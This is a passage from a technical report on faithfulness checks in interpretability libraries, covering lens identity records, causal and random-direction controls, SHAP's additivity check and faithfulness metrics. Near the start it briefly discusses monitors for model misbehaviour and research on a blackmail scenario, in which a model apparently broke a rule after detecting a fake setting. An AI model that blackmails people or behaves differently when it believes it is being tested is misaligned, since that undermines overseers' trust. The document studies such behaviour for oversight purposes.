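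A monitor doesn't necessarily need a faithful lens. Its developers can run it on cases where they know whether the model misbehaved, and count the missed cases and false alarms. A monitor that performs well is useful even if nobody knows whether the model uses the concepts the lens identifies. But a monitor that relies on an incidental pattern may stop working when the model or the behaviour changes, so its developers would have to repeat the evaluation for each new model.

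Investigations of particular incidents rely more on claim tests. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the team needs to explain the causes of misalignment to the public. An investigator may have only one incident and so cannot calculate an error rate. If a lens shows the word "fake" just before a model breaks a rule, the investigator can ablate that concept over many reruns, as Gurnee and colleagues did in the blackmail scenario, and ablate an unrelated concept as a control. Without these tests, the public explanation would rest on a readout that might have had nothing to do with what the model did.

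## Library designs that keep the tests in use

Library developers can't make anyone run a test, but they decide how much work running one takes and whether other people can see that someone skipped it. Some possible designs already exist in part. For example, the files for published tuned lenses have been able to include a small identity record since April 2023, though most of these records are incomplete.

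### Records stored with a fitted lens

The shared collection of tuned lenses contains one lens for Pythia 160M and another for a version whose name ends in "-v0". Both versions have 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, so either lens fits either model, and a shape test would pass even with the wrong pairing. To catch the mistake, the loading software needs a record of which model each lens belongs to.

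levmckinney, in *Lens Migration*, converted 14 lenses to a new file format and gave each one two identifiers. The *revision* is the code Hugging Face assigns to each saved version of a model's files. The *hash* is a fingerprint of the unembedding matrix that changes completely if any number in the matrix changes. The conversion script also included a good equivalence check. It ran ten random vectors through the old and new versions of the lens at every layer, and stopped if any log-probability differed by more than about 0.0001.

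The identifiers got less care. The script asked Hugging Face for each model's latest revision instead of finding out which one the lens had been trained on, and the new files stored the hash under a misspelt name, `unemebd_hash`. The commit history that FAR and EleutherAI keep dates the conversion to 25 April 2023. Less than four weeks later, on 21 May, levmckinney, in *Remove broken unembeding hashes*, deleted most of the hashes without explaining what was wrong with them. The 28 lens files in that change then had these identifiers:

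| Identifiers in the file | Number of lenses |
|---|---|
| Revision only | 14 |
| Hash only | 6 |
| Neither | 8 |
| Both | 0 |

All 14 revisions belong to the lenses from the April conversion, so none of the 28 files has a revision recorded during training. The newer Pythia 160M lens is one of the eight with neither identifier.

It is unclear whether the package checks the hashes that remain. Tuned Lens' *tuned_lens.nn.unembed* documents a function that hashes the unembedding matrix "to identify the model", but not when the package compares the result with a lens file. Twenty-two of the 28 lenses had no hash left to compare. A loader could compare model revisions instead. Transformers keeps the exact revision of a model it has loaded, according to a forum answer in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*.

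Either identifier can cause false alarms or miss real problems. A new revision may only correct a typo in a model's description. The hash covers a single matrix, and the files for LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B list the same hash, so either Vicuna's training left that matrix unchanged or one of the records is wrong. A hash check would catch a TransformerLens model with folded normalisation, which makes a tuned lens apply the gain twice. But it would also reject the harmless setup in the Tuned Lens tutorial, which leaves centring on, because centring changes the unembedding matrix but not the probabilities.

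A more useful record would describe how the lens behaves. The developer could save the KL divergence between the lens's and the model's output distributions at every layer on a few hundred tokens of fixed text, and the loader could repeat the measurement on the user's model. Rounding and a centred unembedding would barely affect the result, but a doubled gain or the wrong version of Pythia should change it noticeably. The measurement takes one forward pass.

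Contributors already produce most of what such a record needs, but they store it apart from the lens, so anyone who downloads only the lens doesn't get it. The training details that Tuned Lens requests go in the upload's description, while the lens's folder holds only the settings and weights. chutommy names the training text on the page for the whole collection. The web page for one set of lenses fitted with *jacobian-lens* also includes the fitting code, which uses 100 prompts.

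| What the record would contain | Case where it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Model revision and a short behavioural test | Two versions of Pythia 160M with the same dimensions |
| Target layer and skipped positions | Jacobian lenses whose settings differ |
| Prediction error on text not used in training | The LLaMA lenses that McKinney withdrew as incorrectly trained |
| Causal score, with the control used | New lenses that nobody has tested with an intervention |

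An empty causal field would also be useful, because users would know that nobody had run the test. The software should write the record from the model in memory while it fits the lens. The April conversion shows what can happen when someone fills in the details later.

A stored score applies only to the data used to compute it. A lens with a good causal score on general web text may do poorly on arithmetic, so the record has to specify which text was used.

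### Experiments that run on a new model

Anthropic released the prompts for its Jacobian lens experiments, so much of a reusable test already exists. A library could add a function that takes a model and a lens and does the following:

1. Ask the two-step questions and drop those the model gets wrong.
2. Swap the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", and count how often the answer changes to match.
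3. Swap the answers instead, and compare the layers at which each swap works.
4. Repeat the swaps with the logit lens's directions.
5. Print the results next to the published ones for Claude.

On Qwen 3.6 27B, the comparison in step 3 would have alerted a user to the problem that Nanda's group found with two-step questions. GPT-2 might answer so few of the questions that the function should return "not applicable". That result needs to look different from a pass, or people will mistake it for one.

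The computation required is a weak objection to this test. For a model 4,096 numbers wide, fitting a Jacobian lens on 100 texts takes 409,600 backward passes, one for each dimension of each text. Trying one swap on each of 50 questions takes 100 forward passes, because each question is run once with the swap and once without. Trying the swap separately at each of 36 layers brings the total to 1,850, since each question still needs just one unaltered run.

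The objection is stronger for causal basis extraction, the slow search for influential directions that *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes. A library version would have to stop at about ten directions per layer.

Developers can also test a method on a network so simple that they know the right answer. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025) describes a library for explaining Hugging Face language models that includes sanity checks on hand-built models. The library also has unit tests for every function, and its developers have tried it on more than 15 model architectures.

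A hand-built network whose three layers multiply a number by 2, 3 and 5 could have caught one of the mistakes in the Olmo lenses. If the first layer's output rises by 1, the final result rises by 3 × 5 = 15. If the first layer's input rises by 1, the result rises by 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Code that reads the input instead of the output returns 30 and fails the test, whereas on Olmo the same mistake produced a matrix that looked almost right. The test runs in a fraction of a second, but it checks only the implementation, and a correctly computed Jacobian lens may still be no use on GPT-2.

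Choosing a pass mark is harder. The swaps' success rate varied even among Claude models, and nobody has established what rate another model's lens needs before people should rely on it. Small changes to the procedure may also change the score, as they do for circuits. A library can avoid setting an arbitrary threshold by printing the new result beside the old ones, with the settings for both.

Somebody also has to maintain the tests, and even the comparatively active TransformerLens project has had to skip some of its own. Developers can reduce the work by keeping prompts, expected answers and published results in plain data files. Then, if a new version of Transformers breaks the code that runs the experiment, someone else can rewrite that code without reconstructing the experiment.

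### SHAP's additivity check and the people who turn it off

SHAP, one of the two packages in the study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues, has run a check by default for years. For models built from decision trees, the contributions that SHAP assigns to the inputs should satisfy this equation:

average prediction + sum of the SHAP values = model's output

If the average prediction is 20 and the SHAP values are 5, −2 and 1, the model's output should be their sum, 24. According to the SHAP documentation, comparing the sum with the output takes little time and will catch "potential unforeseen errors". This check runs only when the user explains the model's raw output, so it doesn't run for someone explaining probabilities, even if they have turned it on.

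In 2021 the check caught a user's SHAP values summing to about 25.7 trillion for a model whose output was about 106,000. The error message listed wrongly shaped data as a possible cause and included a request to report the problem if the shape was correct. It also included instructions for disabling the check if the difference was acceptable.

Other software has turned the check off for its users. EconML, a library for estimating causal effects, calls SHAP with `check_additivity=False`. When SHAP 0.43.0 renamed a class, EconML no longer recognised it, and the check began running again. Reinhold (2024) reported this as a bug and submitted a fix, which the maintainers accepted a week later. The fix turned the check off again for people who used the corrected version, many of whom may never have known it existed.

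There can be good reasons to switch off the check. SHAP's developers have corrected a tolerance that was too tight and a failure caused by an integer overflow. When a rounding error stops their work, users learn to switch the check off, and it then stays off when a real error occurs. The developers of another project disabled the check in their tests and noted that the SHAP values might be inaccurate as a result.

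These are individual cases, so they don't show how many people leave the check on. They do show that a default can disappear between the library that has the check and the person who reads the result. One remedy is to attach the status of every check to the result itself. For an ablation on a batch of eight prompts, a library could return something like this:

```
layer output shape       passed
prompts changed          1 of 8 (warning)
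attention sums to 1      not run (attention access off)
```

The middle line would have exposed the silent errors that followed the July 2025 change in Transformers. To produce it, the library compares each prompt's activation before and after the user's code edits it, then counts the prompts whose activations changed. This needs no extra forward pass. The library should give a warning rather than an error, because a researcher may want to change only one prompt.

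The last line matters because users may be unable to tell a check that was not run from one that passed. nnterp's loading tests and TransformerLens's verify_models program both skip comparisons under some settings, and a status line for each comparison would show which ones were skipped. If a wrapper like EconML turns a check off, the record should name the wrapper.

People can also trust checks like these too much. nnterp's documentation says that a model that loads successfully is "probably working correctly", which is reasonable for access to its modules, but a reader could easily assume that it covers the logit lens too. SHAP's check has the same limit. It compares the SHAP values with the model's output, not with the world, so the values could still have added up perfectly on the census data that Kaur and colleagues tampered with.

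### A random-direction control for each reading

The usual advice, given for example on the personal website Oliver's Notes, is to follow a lens reading with an intervention as a causal test. A library could run both and return the results together.

For the France prompt, the library would remove the "Paris" direction from h₈, measure how much the output changes, and then do the same with 20 random directions. In short pseudocode:

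```
clean, h = run(prompt, save=(layer, position))
token    = lens(h).top_token
v        = unit_length(lens.direction(token))
a        = dot(h, v)            # how much of v is in h

def effect(change):             # one forward pass
    new = run(prompt, replace=(layer, position, h - change))
    return KL(clean, new)

named    = effect(a * v)
controls = [effect(a * random_unit_vector()) for i in 1..20]
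p        = (1 + number of controls >= named) / 21
```

For the logit lens, `lens.direction` returns the token's row of the unembedding matrix, leaving normalisation aside. For a tuned lens it returns that row multiplied by the transpose of A₈, because the lens applies A₈ before unembedding.

The random changes must be as large as the one under test. Suppose h₈ has length 100 and its "Paris" component is 10. Its component along a random direction in 768 dimensions is usually only about 100 / √768 ≈ 3.6. If the library removed h₈'s component along each random direction, it would be comparing a change of 10 with changes of about 3.6, and the "Paris" change could have a larger effect just because it was bigger. The code avoids this by multiplying every direction by the same amount, `a`.

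The test takes 21 forward passes in addition to the one that produced the reading. If the "Paris" direction were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect 1 time in 21, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. If even one random direction has an effect at least as large, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

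Twenty-one passes is not an unusual number. Poché and colleagues say that scoring the importance of input words usually takes 10 to 100 forward passes. A library can also reduce the computation by restarting each run from the saved layer. After layer 8 of GPT-2 small, only four layers remain, so the 21 runs need about as much computation as seven full ones. But an interactive viewer that shows a reading for each of six tokens at each of 12 layers would need 72 tests, or 1,512 passes. It makes more sense to run the test when the user selects a reading or exports a figure.

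If the "Paris" direction passes, the model's output on this prompt is unusually sensitive to removing that direction at layer 8. This would be better evidence than the reading alone, but the direction could pass solely because of its direct effect on the final "Paris" logit, which random directions mostly lack. The library can estimate this direct effect without a forward pass by subtracting the same vector from the saved h₁₂ and decoding the result. If the full intervention changes the output by about the same amount, the test provides little evidence that later layers use the direction.

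Random directions are also a fairly weak control. Many of them may point where the model's activations hardly vary and later layers respond little, so removing a direction could do more damage than removing any of the 20 even if it had nothing to do with Paris. The directions that the lens assigns to 20 other tokens would be a stronger control with the same amount of compute. If removing the direction for "Rome" or "cheese" does as much damage as removing the one for "Paris", the "Paris" direction is in a sensitive part of the residual stream, but its label may be wrong.

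Neither version shows that GPT-2 looks up capitals by layer 8, or that the result holds for Italy. A failure is also inconclusive, because another component may take over or another position may hold the same information.

A random-vector control built into the library would have helped in several of the earlier cases. If an intervention reaches only the first prompt in a batch of eight, the other seven prompts give 21 effects of exactly zero, and p is 1. In nnsight's steering recipe, a user who replaces the random placeholder with a real vector deletes the comparison, which couldn't happen if the library generated its own random vectors. The control would not have exposed the apparent success in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, where nine filler tokens took first place on all 60 prompts, because removing the direction for a comma may well affect a model that is about to write a comma.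 The right control for that case is to score each readout against the answer to a different prompt.

Running the test many times weakens it. Suppose a lens picks directions no better than chance at all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. If the results were independent, the probability that at least one layer passes would be:

1 − (20/21)¹² ≈ 0.44

To keep that probability below 5% with the simplest correction, each layer has to reach p ≤ 0.05/12. This takes 239 random directions, or 240 extra passes per layer. A researcher can also try prompts until one passes and publish only that one. The library could count the tests in a session and print the total with the result, though a researcher could evade the count by starting a new session.

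I would replace the green tick with the effects, such as 0.9 bits for "Paris" and 0.01 to 0.06 bits for the random directions. A reader can then see whether the named direction's effect is only slightly larger than those of the random directions. A low p-value alone would be misleading when the effect is small.

### Faithfulness metrics in the same package

Interpreto puts methods and their evaluation in one package. It has ten methods for scoring how much each input word matters to a prediction, and two measures of the quality of those scores. When a classifier predicts joy for the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", the explanation highlights "thrilled".

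*Deletion* removes the words in order of their supposed importance and averages the model's confidence along the way, so a lower score is better. Suppose the probability of joy starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 as the first four words are removed, for an average of 0.38. A bad explanation that ranks "thrilled" fourth might give 0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, for an average of 0.77. *Insertion* starts with the words missing and adds them back in the same order, so a higher score is better.

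These tests intervene on the input to check whether the highlighted words affect the model's prediction. They take about as much compute as the explanation itself, roughly one forward pass per word. But a sentence with its main word missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the score depends on what replaces the word. Circuit researchers have the same problem when they choose between zero, mean and resampling ablation.

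Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, includes an *infidelity* metric that changes the input and compares the resulting change in the output with the change the explanation predicts. If an explanation attributes 2 points of the joy logit to "thrilled", but removing the word lowers the logit by only 0.5, the squared error is (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25. Captum also measures how much an explanation changes after a tiny change to the input, but stability is weak evidence of faithfulness because a very stable explanation can still be wrong.

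Quantus specialises in evaluation and has many more metrics. Some of them randomise the model's weights and check whether the explanation changes. This check would be a useful default for sparse autoencoders, because Heap and colleagues got similar interpretability scores from trained transformers and transformers with random weights.

Interpreto's other module, for concepts learned from activations, is closer to mechanistic interpretability and runs on nnsight. Poché and colleagues count seven metrics for it, including these:

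| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | How closely the concepts reproduce the original activations |
| FID | Whether the reproduced activations have a similar overall distribution |
| Sparsity | How few concepts are active at once |
| Stability | Whether the method finds similar concepts again |
| ConSim | Whether the explanations help someone predict the model's output |

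Poché and colleagues class the first two as measures of faithfulness, but they measure faithfulness to the activations, which is a weaker property than faithfulness in this report's sense. A set of concepts can reproduce h₈ almost perfectly even if the model never uses some of them. Labeling such a score "faithfulness" may lead users to think they have run a causal test, so libraries should name each metric after what it compares.

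In their comparison of attribution libraries, Poché and colleagues list faithfulness metrics for Captum and Ferret but not for Inseq or SHAP. They list no metrics for nnsight, nnterp or TransformerLens, but these packages mainly give access to a model's internals, so it isn't obvious which metric they should include. TransformerLens has since added its test of the Jacobian lens.

Including the metrics in the package makes them easy to run, but users may still not come across them. Interpreto's two short attribution examples compute an explanation and plot it without calling either metric. Poché and colleagues describe a hypothetical user debugging an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible although several predictions are wrong, and the concepts suggest that the model confuses fear with sadness. The actual cause is that two data sources number the emotions differently. The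 user discovers this through "further checks" on the data, which no explanation score would have replaced.

Once a package prints a score, people will also choose methods by it. Someone who tries all ten attribution methods and keeps the one with the best deletion score has partly selected for a method that highlights words whose removal confuses the classifier. Scoring the chosen method on new sentences, with a different way of removing words, would reduce the problem.

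### Leaving the tests to reviewers and benchmarks

There is a good case for keeping libraries small. nnsight works with any PyTorch network, so its developers can't know what experiment a user is running or which control would suit it. Each extra test also gives a small team more to maintain. If journals and conferences required evidence from these tests instead, the rule would also apply to researchers who write their own code, and so to cases like Noël's withdrawn conclusion about sparse autoencoders.

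But reviewers have little time to enforce such a rule, since going through a single repository can take hours. Large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS already require a checklist, but an author can answer "yes" to a question about controls after running a poor one. Nobody appears to have measured whether checklists or changes to a library's defaults lead interpretability researchers to run more interventions. Lin and Liu's figures on patching papers are too small to settle this, and the evidence from SHAP is anecdotal.

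A benchmark can enforce a control more reliably than a library can, because the organisers run it. SAEScientist-Bench includes its controls in every steering score, so an agent can't gain by leaving them out. But this works only for the tasks in the benchmark, and developers will tune their methods to what the organisers measure, as they would with a score inside a library.

Reviewing would be much easier if the library saved the status of its checks and the results of its controls to a file. Conferences could ask authors to submit that file, and ask those who use custom code to provide the same information by hand. A reviewer could then check in a minute or two whether a random-direction control exists, but would still need to understand the experiment to decide whether it was the right control.
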